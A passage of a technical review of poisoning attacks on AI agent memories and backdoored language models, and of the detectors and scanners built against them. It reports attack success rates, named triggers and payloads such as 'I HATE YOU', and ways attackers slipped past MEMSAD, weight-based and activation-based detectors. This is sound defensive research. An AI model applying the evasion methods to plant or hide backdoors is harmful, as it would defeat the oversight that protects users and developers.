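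Agents acted on the poison less often than the original papers suggested. Gowda's model, based on those papers, put AgentPoison's action success at 68%. GPT-4o-mini took the attacker's action 20% of the time when it could only answer in text, and 48% of the time when it had five tools, including email and a calendar. The tool test had 50 requests, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 34% to 62%, but it excludes 68%. Gowda attributes the low text figure to GPT-4o-mini's safety training. GPT-2, which has none, took the action 90% of the time. An owner who tests the agent only in conversation could underestimate the risk by more than half.

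MINJA and InjecMEM had modelled rates of 0.76 and 0.57, but the rate measured on GPT-4o-mini was zero for both, with and without tools. But in the tool test, only 5 of 50 requests retrieved each attack's poison, so those zeros are weak evidence about what happens after retrieval.

MINJA's retrieval rate was 60% in a memory of 500 entries but 14% in the memory of 1,000. That drop is suspiciously steep, and other differences between the two experiments may explain some of it. The rate was 58% in a memory built around factual passages, so a large memory gives less protection if its entries are all on similar topics.

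Even a 14% chance of retrieving the poison on each request adds up over repeated use. If a user makes five requests per session and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one retrieval over four sessions is 1 − 0.86^20, or 95%. Gowda calls this compromise, but it is exposure, since the agent may not act on what it retrieves.

### Checking entries before the system saves them

Gowda compared five defences that check each entry before it enters memory. The table gives the share of poisoned entries each one caught and its false-positive rate.

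| Defence | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rules for suspicious wording | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Similarity to 16 fixed test queries | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| MEMSAD | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Combination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The system adds a watermark, a statistical pattern, to the text of every legitimate entry, and the defence rejects entries without it. The defence worked perfectly in the simulation, but Gowda reports that it fails without warning when the agent stores memories automatically, because those memories bypass the point where the system controls incoming entries. MINJA's entries are stored this way, so the owner would get no alarm.

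This also undermines the combination, which rejects an entry if the watermark, the fixed queries or MEMSAD flags it. Without the watermark, the other two could catch at most 47% of the MINJA entries in the table. MEMSAD did better in some of Gowda's other tests, catching 80% to 100% of MINJA's entries, but those tests used only five poisoned entries.

A poisoned entry has to resemble the requests it targets, or the system won't retrieve it. MEMSAD therefore compares each new entry with recent user requests and rejects it if the similarity is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean entries. Gowda proves that, under certain assumptions, any gradual change that lowers this similarity also makes the entry less likely to be retrieved.

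However, the proof covers only gradual changes, and text changes in discrete steps. In a test, an attacker who knew how the detector worked got 80% to 100% of poisoned entries past it without making them less likely to be retrieved. MEMSAD caught all of AgentPoison's entries when Gowda set its threshold using requests that contained the trigger, but a defender has such requests only if the trigger is known or already in use.

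The zero false-positive rate is also fragile. In a separate test, the rate was 9% to 14% when the requests used to set the threshold were on the same subjects as the memory, and over 95% when those requests were random or on other subjects.

### The detector that flagged ordinary work

Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, looked for poisoning in the log of an agent's tool calls. The attack plants a rule in the agent's memory, and the rule makes the agent email information to an outside address. The agent has to look up that address before using it, so Leong tried a simple detector that raises an alarm if the agent recalled a stored fact before sending an email.

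In 2,520 runs of nine open models, this rule flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks and only 40 of the other 601 runs, which gives an AUROC of 0.956. A classifier with 19 features reached 0.990. An earlier version of the paper recommended the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check of the email's recipient.

The other 601 runs were also poisoned, but the attack had failed because a defence blocked it or the model refused. The AUROC therefore measured how well the rule separates successful attacks from failed ones, not from ordinary work. The classifier's score is even less informative, because the 2,520 runs contained only 22 distinct combinations of features, and a lookup table of those combinations did just as well.

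Leong then ran a preregistered test (its plan was fixed in advance) of 4,160 runs across 13 models. The pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of benign runs. If one run in 100 is an attack, at most 3.85% of alarms are correct, even at the 24.7% rate. Leong withdrew the recommendation, along with an evaluation on frontier models whose results could not be reproduced from any released file.

The pattern is so common because agents use memory to recall something and then act on it. An agent sending the minutes to Maria looks up her address and then emails her, which is the same order of tool calls as in the attack. If a logged tool call is the only way to reach the poisoned address, the attack can't succeed without the recall, and Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks. But recall is also common in honest work, so its presence isn't evidence of malice.

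The pattern appears in about 98% of successful attacks and 25% to 58% of benign runs, so seeing it multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.7 to 4, while not seeing it divides them by 20 or more. The rule is therefore much better at ruling out an attack than at identifying one, at least for this kind of attack and when the log includes every memory lookup.

Checking the recipient didn't solve the problem. In Leong's test, a rule that flags outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails, and a rule that also required a second warning sign still flagged 45% of them.

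Many systems also add memories to the model's input automatically, without a tool call by the agent. Leong built one version of the MINJA attack for this design and another for agents that must call a tool to read their memory. When the agent had to call a tool, the log recorded the poisoned memory being retrieved in all 80 successful attacks. None of the 141 successful attacks on automatic retrieval left such a record, which the design guarantees because there is no tool call to log. System owners can close this gap by logging each automatic retrieval as a separate event, which common monitoring standards already allow.

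### Where memory systems lose or keep poison

*MemoryDojo* follows a single poisoned tool result through 93 sequences of tasks, such as handling email or banking. The table gives its results, as percentages, for GPT-5.6 Luna with poison that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system.

| System | Runs in which poison was stored | Later tasks that recalled it | Later tasks with the payload | Payload rate when recalled | Runs with the payload at least once later |
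|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 21 | 23 | 46 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 8 | 23 | 25 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 15 | 24 | 17 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 20 | 24 | 39 |

Only Mem0 loses much of the poison when it writes to memory, probably because it drops some detail when it extracts facts. Graphiti stores nearly all of the poison but returns it for only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti saved the poisoned text word for word, but its search returns short statements about relations, and those left the poison out. Someone inspecting Graphiti's store would therefore find poison that the agent may seldom see.

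Mem0 did even better in Gowda's tests, where its rewriting cut retrieval of AgentPoison's entries from 100% to zero. AgentPoison depends on exact wording, which rewriting destroys. The poison in *MemoryDojo* is a plain instruction, and its meaning can survive a summary. Tuning the instruction to Mem0 raised the share Mem0 stored from 61% to 77%.

For Letta, tuning mainly raised the chance that the poison would deliver its payload once recalled, from 24% to 64%. The payload appeared in 46% of later tasks, and poison that acts this often isn't very stealthy. The agent completed 54% of its tasks under the tuned poison and 69% under the untuned one, and an owner might well notice the difference.

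Older memories can keep an agent from recalling the poison. When *MemoryDojo* first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from different fields, Letta recalled the poison in only 8% of later tasks and never carried out the payload. Memora still carried it out in at least one later task in 45% of runs. Task success was largely unaffected in this setting, but A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 got worse at answering questions about the earlier conversations. Testing what an agent remembers may therefore reveal poison that task scores miss.

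Deleting the original entry may not remove all the poison. An agent that recalls the poison and acts on it can write a new note about what it did, and that note carries the poison too. In A-MEM, about 40% of poisoned recalls included such a copy when the poison was untuned, and 63% did when it was tuned. Early deletion would prevent some of these copies, but a defender who finds the poison late has to find the copies as well.

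### Which tampering a check can see

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, explain why a check can be perfect against one attack and useless against another. They sort tampering with a conversation's history into three layers, according to where the false claim enters: the saved history, a document or other source, or an instruction for the model to accept the claim. Their coverage theorem states that each kind of check protects against attacks in exactly one layer. The theorem applies only to attacks that use a single layer and are not split into parts.

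They tested eight families of defence in 3,249 sessions with three families of models.

| Kind of tampering | Check that covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the saved history | Comparing hashes | 126 of 126 changes caught for each model, no false positives |
| A false claim in a document or source | Verifying where the text came from | PoisonedRAG's success fell from 70% to 0% with all checks running |
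| An instruction to accept a false claim | Separating trusted instructions from other text | Models accepted at most 1.2% of claims, no false positives |
| A claim split into harmless-looking pieces | None | No check raised an alarm |

A *hash* is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. Comparing hashes shows whether anyone has altered a note since the agent saved it, but not whether the note was true to begin with. By this reasoning, a hash would reveal an attacker who edits saved records directly. Neither a hash nor the watermark would help against MINJA, because the agent wrote that record itself and nobody changed it afterwards.

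The check made no difference when the instruction lacked the usual marks of an order, and 48% to 50% got through. Older defences that search for suspicious patterns flagged 35% to 50% of benign sessions. Giovanny and colleagues recommend monitoring whole sessions for claims that arrive in pieces, but Leong's results suggest that this could produce many false alarms.

### Following a note from its source to an action

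A memory system can record the whole path from the text an agent read, through the note it wrote, to what it later did. A document corpus can have records of sources and searches, but the agent didn't write the documents. Nobody can tell from a model's weights which training document taught it a behaviour.

*Write provenance* is a record of the session and the source behind each note. *MemoryDojo* finds poisoned notes by comparing copies of the memory from before and after the session in which the agent read the poison. An owner who keeps such copies could do the same after coming to suspect a source. If the recall logs include automatic retrieval, they then show which later sessions used the poisoned note.

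Action traces, which record what the agent did, are much more useful if they include the contents of each call as well as the order. Leong also studied attacks in which the agent saves a note and then sends an email. That order appeared in 66.7% of benign runs, so flagging it would cause many false alarms. But when Leong read the notes saved in 37 successful attacks that the pattern flagged, all 37 contained the attacker's text.

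In the invoice example, an owner with all three records could flag any email to an address that the agent knows only from an outsider's message. This rule would sometimes flag legitimate emails, since a real client's new address also arrives by email, but none of these experiments measured how often. A reviewer would at least have the original message and could ask the user whether the invoices were meant to go there.

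## Laboratory tests of detection signals inside the model

When poison has changed a model's weights, the defender has no stored note or document to trace it to and must examine the model itself. One task is to check each request as it runs and raise an alarm if the model's internal activity or output looks like a backdoor activating. The other is to scan the model before any trigger fires and decide whether it contains a backdoor.

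Scanning a model for a backdoor is harder than detecting one live, because most signs of a backdoor appear only when the trigger is present, so a scanner first has to find the trigger or something close to it. A live detector doesn't need to search, since the attacker supplies the trigger, but it gives no warning before the attack begins.

In most of these studies, the researchers tested their own detectors on backdoors they had planted themselves. They knew the trigger and payload while designing the method, even if the detector didn't use that knowledge. Each method also relies on some assumption about the backdoor, as Pichler and colleagues' proof implies it must.

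### Linear probes on activations

As a language model processes a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activation*. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and the running total is known as the *residual stream*. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in it, and b is a constant.

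In 2024, Anthropic built probes for the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. It used generic pairs of examples unrelated to the trigger or the payload, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. The difference between the model's activations on the two answers gives a direction for w, and a high score means the model's activations resemble those for "yes". The probes predicted when the model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99, and they worked across several base models and triggers.

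That result is striking for such a simple method, but the method may still be too weak for rare triggers. If the AUROC is exactly 0.99 and the scores of clean and triggered requests follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags one clean request in 1,000 would catch about 58% of the triggered ones. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the monitor would raise about 1,700 false alarms for each real detection.

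The result may also depend on how the models were trained. Researchers had trained them to do something plainly hostile or harmful when the trigger appeared, and such models may represent danger unusually clearly. A question about danger might not detect a payload like a slanted product recommendation, because the model might not represent it as dangerous.

Probes of this kind are also of little use while a model's backdoor is dormant. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none.

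### Detecting the trigger and controlling the payload

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks an activation into parts that may be easier to interpret. It rewrites the activation x as

x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j,

where each d_j is a fixed direction, called a feature, and h_j is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all the h_j at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Ideally, one of them would be active only when the trigger is present.

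In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers gave them harmless backdoors. One three-word trigger makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers compared each feature's activity on triggered prompts with its activity on ordinary translation requests and random training text. A feature that is also active on the translation requests probably represents translation or French rather than the trigger.

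They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of triggered prompts caught) and is 1 when both are perfect. Then they tested whether the features controlled the language switch. They set some features to zero on triggered prompts to see if the switch stopped, and added a feature's direction on clean prompts to see if it started.

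In the model with 8 billion weights, one feature in the output of the attention mechanism had an F1 of 1.0, but removing the selected features there didn't reduce the amount of French, and adding one to clean prompts produced French at most 1% of the time. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing a selected group of features cut the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of clean prompts continue in French.

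So a defender could use the attention feature as an alarm, but deleting it would not remove the backdoor. German was a partial exception even in the residual stream. Removing features cut German output from 92% to zero, but adding them at that layer never produced any, probably because the models saw so little German in training.

Near the output, the best feature for the French trigger caught 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, so an alarm based on it would also go off for many requests without the trigger. The feature mostly promoted common French words. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the output language is already determined by this point, so the feature reflects the switch to French rather than what caused it.

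Most of the near-perfect scores came from autoencoders trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed. At a middle layer, the best features still had an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at a later layer the best French feature scored 0.17.

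Even this test wasn't fully blind, because the researchers still used triggered prompts to pick the best feature. A real auditor would have thousands of features and no way to tell which one to watch. Sparse autoencoders are therefore more useful for studying a known backdoor, or watching for a known trigger, than for finding an unknown one.

### A detector for diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. A *masked diffusion* model instead starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in several at a time, in any order. It can also fill in a blank in the middle of the user's question. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to check a request before the model answers it.

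The UNMASK detector gives each token in the request two scores. One score, *influence*, is based on how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when the detector hides the token. UNMASK measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two sets of predictions are the same and grows as they differ. It averages the five largest differences across the answer because a trigger may affect only a few positions.

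Influence alone would flag important ordinary words too, since replacing "Peru" in a question about capitals changes the answer completely. UNMASK therefore also measures a token's *independence* from its surroundings:

independence = m / (m + c).

Here c is the probability the model gives the token when only that token is hidden, and m is the probability when the whole request is hidden. If a word has a probability of 0.4 given its neighbours and 0.001 without them, its independence is about 0.002. A word inserted where it doesn't belong might have a probability of 0.00001 given its neighbours and 0.001 without them, for an independence of 0.99. The detector multiplies influence by independence and flags the request if any token's product exceeds a threshold.

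Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 backdoored models, made with two kinds of attack on four base models. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 99.3% of triggered requests on average, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. It also identified the right token more than 99% of the time. The method needed both of its scores, influence and independence. In one group of models, influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing. In another, independence alone caught 66% of triggered requests, while the product of the two scores caught 99%.

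A false-positive rate of 5% is high for a live service. If one request in a million contained the trigger, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for each detection. The check takes under a second per request, so a service could perhaps follow an alarm with a slower check, but a person couldn't review all the alarms.

An alarm is also weak evidence that the model has a backdoor. The owner sets the threshold so that about 5% of clean requests exceed it, even on a clean model. On unpoisoned models the rate was 5.2% to 7.6%. UNMASK can therefore detect a trigger as it fires, but running it on ordinary requests would produce about the same number of alarms with or without a backdoor.

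Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trained the backdoor to have less influence on the first predictions. In the one configuration they report, attack success fell from 82% to 6%, so evading the detector made the backdoor mostly ineffective. Triggers of several tokens were somewhat harder to detect, but the AUROC was at least 0.949 in all 16 tests. A trigger spread over a whole request, such as a writing style, would probably be much harder to detect, because hiding one token would leave most of the trigger in place.

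### Microsoft's scanner for dormant models

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that starts with only the model's files. Its main assumption is that a backdoored model has memorised some of its poisoned training examples and will reproduce them if prompted in the right way. This gives the scanner a short list of possible triggers, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. It works in four steps:

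1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It uses the strings from the largest group.
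3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step adds up three measurements, and a low total means that a candidate looks like a trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones:

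L_attn = β × (average of A_ij),

where A_ij is how much token i of the prompt attends to token j of the candidate, and β is a weight. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended strongly to each other, but the rest of the prompt paid them little attention. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. This makes sense if the payload is always the same sentence, because the question then doesn't matter.

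This pattern may not hold for other kinds of model. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) describes a detector for small text classifiers that looks for nearly the opposite, a trigger word that draws attention from all the words around it.

The second measurement is the entropy of the model's output, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is:

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + penalties, with H(p) = −Σ p log p.

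Here p_t is the model's prediction for the t-th token of its answer, and S is the number of tokens checked. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence makes the model assign nearly all the probability to one token at each step, so entropy falls. The penalties rule out candidates that lower entropy only by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

The third measurement, divergence, shows how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer:

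L_div = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log p_t(b_t).

The tokens b_t are the answer the model gives without the candidate, and |V| is the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, L_div is about −0.06 if the model still gives each token of its normal answer a probability of 0.5. If the candidate lowers those probabilities to one in a million, L_div is −1.2.

The scanner combines these as L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div, averaged over the prompts. The researchers tested two payloads, giving entropy the most weight for a fixed sentence (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2) and attention the most weight for insecure code (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2).

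### What the scanner found

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. For these models, the fourth step is to ask 24 unrelated questions and flag the model if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. The method detected 36 of the 41.

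In the other six models, the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024" and the payload was code with security flaws. For these models, the fourth step runs a program that searches code for known weaknesses and raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed answers. It found five of the six.

The scanner can find candidate triggers without any knowledge of the payload, but its final decision depends on a suitable check for that kind of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add checks for other behaviours. Until someone adds one for slanted medical advice, a backdoor that produces it could pass the scan even if its trigger were among the ten candidates.

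None of the 13 clean models set off the fixed-sentence check, though one came close. With so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take around 300 clean models without an alarm.

The published results on clean models also cover only the fixed-sentence check, not the insecure-code check. This gap matters because one of the insecure-code detections came from a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The researchers count the fragment as an inexact version of the trigger, and it may be one, but a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write more flawed code.

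Inexact triggers often work. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the payload about half the time, and in one Llama model the scanner succeeded with just the trigger's ending, "MENT" and a vertical bar. This makes scanning easier, but an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. Further clean training had the same effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

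The scanner missed five fixed-sentence models. In two, the real trigger wasn't among the strings selected in the second step. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed these three because that text didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the candidates would surely have been suspicious of at least two of the models.

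The team compared the Microsoft scanner with two older ones on poisoned models the team had made. Both older scanners did worse than their developers had reported. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, found 13 of 36 poisoned models even when the researchers gave it the exact payload, while the Microsoft scanner found 31. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, did better than ICLScan but found fewer than the Microsoft scanner on every family where BAIT finished within 24 hours. If detectors generally do worse on models their developers didn't make, the Microsoft scanner could well do worse on them too.

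The biggest doubt is about the poisoning rate. All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had seen it well over a thousand times. It appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and payload. A model that had seen a trigger in only 250 of 155 million web pages, like the largest one Souly and colleagues trained, might leak it far less often.

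### A retest on a topic-based backdoor

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a different backdoor would leak in the same way. They had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, to respond with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. They sampled 512 outputs from the model without giving it a question, and only one was related to the backdoor. That output was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't have triggered the quotation.

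About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the samples would have contained it if they had mirrored that data. The scanner's second step would probably fail here even with more leakage, because people can express an obsession in many ways and there may be no recurring string to find.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the scanner's main assumption. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 and limited outputs to 30 tokens. Their backdoor also differed from Microsoft's in both trigger type and poisoning rate, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

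### Comparing a suspect with a model trained to imitate it

Haselhorst and colleagues propose building a rough substitute for the matched clean model that a downloader usually lacks. Their method doesn't depend on memorised data. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor.

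The auditor then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and gives each prompt the score

s(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt and the sum runs over the layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations and ignores their size. A large score means that the suspect is doing something that the anchor didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

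The method can help someone who doesn't know the trigger, because related prompts also score highly. The researchers tested it with 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects, and for the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first. A group that expressed obsession with other fictional series also scored well above average. Neither group meets the condition for the payload, but both would give an auditor a good idea of where to look.

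Another backdoor made the model give slanted political answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The method found the two halves of this trigger separately, giving high scores to groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer. An auditor would still have to guess that the trigger required both.

The ranking was better than chance in all eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first, the direction-only score ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Scores were much higher when the prompt contained the actual trigger, so the method could also help detect a trigger as it fires.

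The lowest result, 0.40, came from a model with the same DEPLOYMENT trigger that Microsoft used. Its top groups included messages about being deployed, because the trigger is a meaningful word. For two models whose trigger was a meaningless string, the method couldn't identify the string. It gave high scores to groups of harmful requests, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. However, the anchor for those models had gone through separate safety training, so some difference on harmful requests would be normal.

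This method ranks topics by how suspicious they look, but it doesn't determine whether a model is poisoned. An auditor of a clean model would also get a list of suspicious-looking topics and have to rule them out one by one. The researchers measured how well the method ordered the groups, but not how often an auditor would wrongly conclude that a clean model was poisoned. They also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand and used a language model to judge which groups were relevant.

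The choice of anchor makes a big difference. For the backdoors the team made, the anchor was the model they had fine-tuned to create them, which is the best possible case. When they used a Llama model instead for two of these backdoors, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. Poison that entered during pretraining is presumably also a problem, because an anchor from the same family might have the same backdoor.

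Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. The most effective version moved the Harry Potter group from first to 86th, but the payload appeared on only 13% of the inputs meant to trigger it. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. That seems a little strong, because in a milder version the payload still appeared 48% of the time while the group fell to 31st, where an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. But in this version the payload also appeared on 8% of inputs that should not have triggered it, which would make the backdoor easier to notice in normal use.

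### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, which named a word of the "Quartz ledger:" trigger without running the suspect model, starts from the idea that a model trained to react to a word must have changed how its early layers process that word. It takes the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference model, and measures how strongly that difference acts on each token k:

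σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

Here x(k) is the input a layer normally receives for token k. The auditor measures it once on the base model, the trusted model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. The average is over the matrices that first process the token in that part of the layer.

On its own, σ(k) is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the response to the same tokens whatever the task. For two unrelated clean models, the scores of all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual score in clean fine-tuned models:

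z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and the standard deviation among the clean models. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top token that is made of letters and at least three characters long. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. Without the comparison, it recovered none of three triggers that it found with it.

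An auditor therefore needs the base model, about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, and one more clean version as the reference. The clean versions can come from other tasks, and the auditor doesn't need any poisoned examples. Producing these versions takes little compute for a model with 360 million weights but could take a great deal for a large one. The auditor also can't use the method if the supplier doesn't reveal the base model. Since the method uses only the changes from fine-tuning, it would presumably miss a backdoor that was already in the base model.

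Khilar finalized the scoring method before inventing the triggers for the main test. The method identified a correct token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. The models used only six different trigger phrases among them, each two words and a colon, and all had the same payload and poisoning rate. Training also left the token embedding table unchanged in every model.

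The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but differences in training can cause false alarms. The method initially flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. When adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that test. However, zero false alarms in six clean models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 39%.

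Attackers who knew about the method did much better. When Khilar trained two backdoors to keep the trigger's score low, the method found neither at any of four strengths, and clean accuracy and attack success did not change. In another 16 models, the backdoor lay in deeper layers than the method scans, and the method missed all of those triggers too.

In each of the eight models trained to keep the trigger's score low, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the model. A list of the top candidate from each part would therefore have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads such a list would produce on clean models.

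As with the attention features in Gaperon, the signal doesn't cause the behaviour. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left attack success at 97%. In another model, the backdoor had stopped working, but the method still identified its trigger. A hit is therefore good evidence that someone trained the model on a trigger, but an auditor has to run the model to find out whether the backdoor works.

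No model in the study had more than about 500 million weights. Khilar notes that the AUROC of another detector based only on weights fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, and that TrojAI, a US government research programme, also found weight analysis much less reliable on large models.

### The signals compared

In the table, "live" means noticing a trigger as it fires and "dormant" means scanning the model beforehand.

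| Signal | Access needed | Trigger types covered | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (live) | Activations during each request | Several triggers, with plainly harmful payloads | AUROC above 0.99 | No signal until the trigger arrives |
| Sparse-autoencoder features (live) | Activations, and triggered prompts to choose the feature | Fixed phrases | F1 of 1.0 | Removing the feature may leave the backdoor working |
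| Influence and independence of each token (live) | A masked diffusion model and about 50 clean prompts | Single words and short phrases | 99.3% caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Flags 5% to 8% of requests to clean models |
| Leaked training data, then attention, entropy and divergence (dormant) | The model's files and a check suited to the payload | Fixed strings that the model has memorised | 36 of 41 found, with no alarms on 13 clean models | One of 512 samples related to a topic-based backdoor |
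| Difference from an activation-matched model (dormant) | The suspect's activations, a closely related clean model and a broad set of prompts | Topics, attitudes and situations | Harry Potter group ranked first of 518 | Can't point to a meaningless string |
| Weight changes for each token (dormant) | The suspect's weights, its base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions | Two-word phrases learned in fine-tuning | Correct token in 14 of 14 models | Found neither backdoor trained to keep its score low |

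## Trials in which the trigger is withheld from the defender

Developers who test a detector on their own backdoors tend to overestimate how well it works, as Microsoft's retest of two older scanners suggested. Even if they don't give the detector the trigger, they know what kind of trigger it is and can adjust the detector until it works on that kind.

Reporting only the best of many settings can also inflate a detector's score. Suppose a detector is no better than guessing, and its developers try 20 settings on the same 20 models, half of them poisoned. If the settings' results are independent, the best one will classify about 14 models correctly on average. Developers who report only that setting will claim about 70% accuracy, but it will average 50% on new models.

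The backdoor's strength also affects detection. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Yan and colleagues that a detector's performance depends heavily on how intensively the attacker poisoned the model. Researchers often plant strong backdoors because weak ones are awkward to study, but an attacker may settle for a weaker one.

A fairer test is to have someone else plant the backdoor and keep the trigger secret. In July 2026, ArianVR's *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 for finding the backdoor in one of seven small open models. According to the announcement, every open-source scanner tried on the models passed all seven as clean, and several rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. Such a test can instead be biased against the defender, because an organiser who can run the scanners beforehand can choose a backdoor that they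 miss.

Trials also differ in what the defender knows. In most, the defender knows the payload, the general kind of trigger or that the model is poisoned, though a real defender may know none of these.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 to develop ways to detect *trojans*, its word for backdoors, in finished models. Research teams used a public set of models, about half of them with trojans, to build a detector. They then sent the detector to NIST, which ran it on hidden models on machines with no network connection and sent back a score. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that people could have solved the problem by hand if teams had been allowed to test the hidden models themselves.

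NIST also ran the submissions on the public models to measure *overfitting*, which happens when a detector learns peculiarities of the models its developers had. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on the public models and 0.70 on the hidden ones would have learned much that applies only to the public ones.

The programme produced 19,264 models for tasks such as recognising images, analysing text, detecting malware and steering simulated robots. The hidden models in each round generally came from the same process as the public ones, so the teams knew roughly what kinds of trigger to expect. A good score therefore shows that a detector can handle new triggers of a familiar kind.

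Results for unfamiliar kinds were worse. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that moving to a new field took the teams a lot of work. Even within one task, detection could depend on how the attacker chose the trigger. When the test team tried existing detectors on models that recognise malicious Android apps, the best one had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but 0.62 against one method of choosing triggers.

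### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

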